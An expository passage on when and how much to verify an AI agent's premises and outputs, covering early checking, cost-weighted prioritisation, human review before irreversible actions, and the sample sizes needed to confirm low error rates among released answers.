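Checking early also saves work. If an agent takes a wrong figure from a web page at step 3 of a 50-step analysis, checking it immediately may take two minutes, but someone who discovers the error at the end has to find and redo every later step that used the figure. So it makes sense to check premises before the system reuses them or stores them in memory, and to record which conclusions depend on which premises.

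The amount of checking should depend on the cost of an error as well as its likelihood. If a claim has a 1% chance of being false and an error would cost $100,000, a reliable 30-minute check saves an expected $1,000, or about $33 a minute. A five-minute check of a claim with a 20% chance of being false, where an error would cost only $50, saves an expected $10, or $2 a minute, so the first claim should be checked first even though it is less likely to be false.

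How much checking an output needs depends partly on how easily a mistake can be undone. A mistake in an internal draft is easy to correct, so a quick check may be enough. Before a system files a document with a court, sends a payment or deletes data, a person should have independent evidence that the action is right.

Firms that let a system release some answers without review should report both coverage and selective risk, measured on fresh cases. In *The Checking Problem*, choosing the cut-off with hindsight understated the amount of reviewing by a factor of about 2.7.

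Confirming a very low selective risk takes many cases. If reviewers find no errors in 100 randomly chosen answers that the system released, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600 thoroughly checked, error-free answers.
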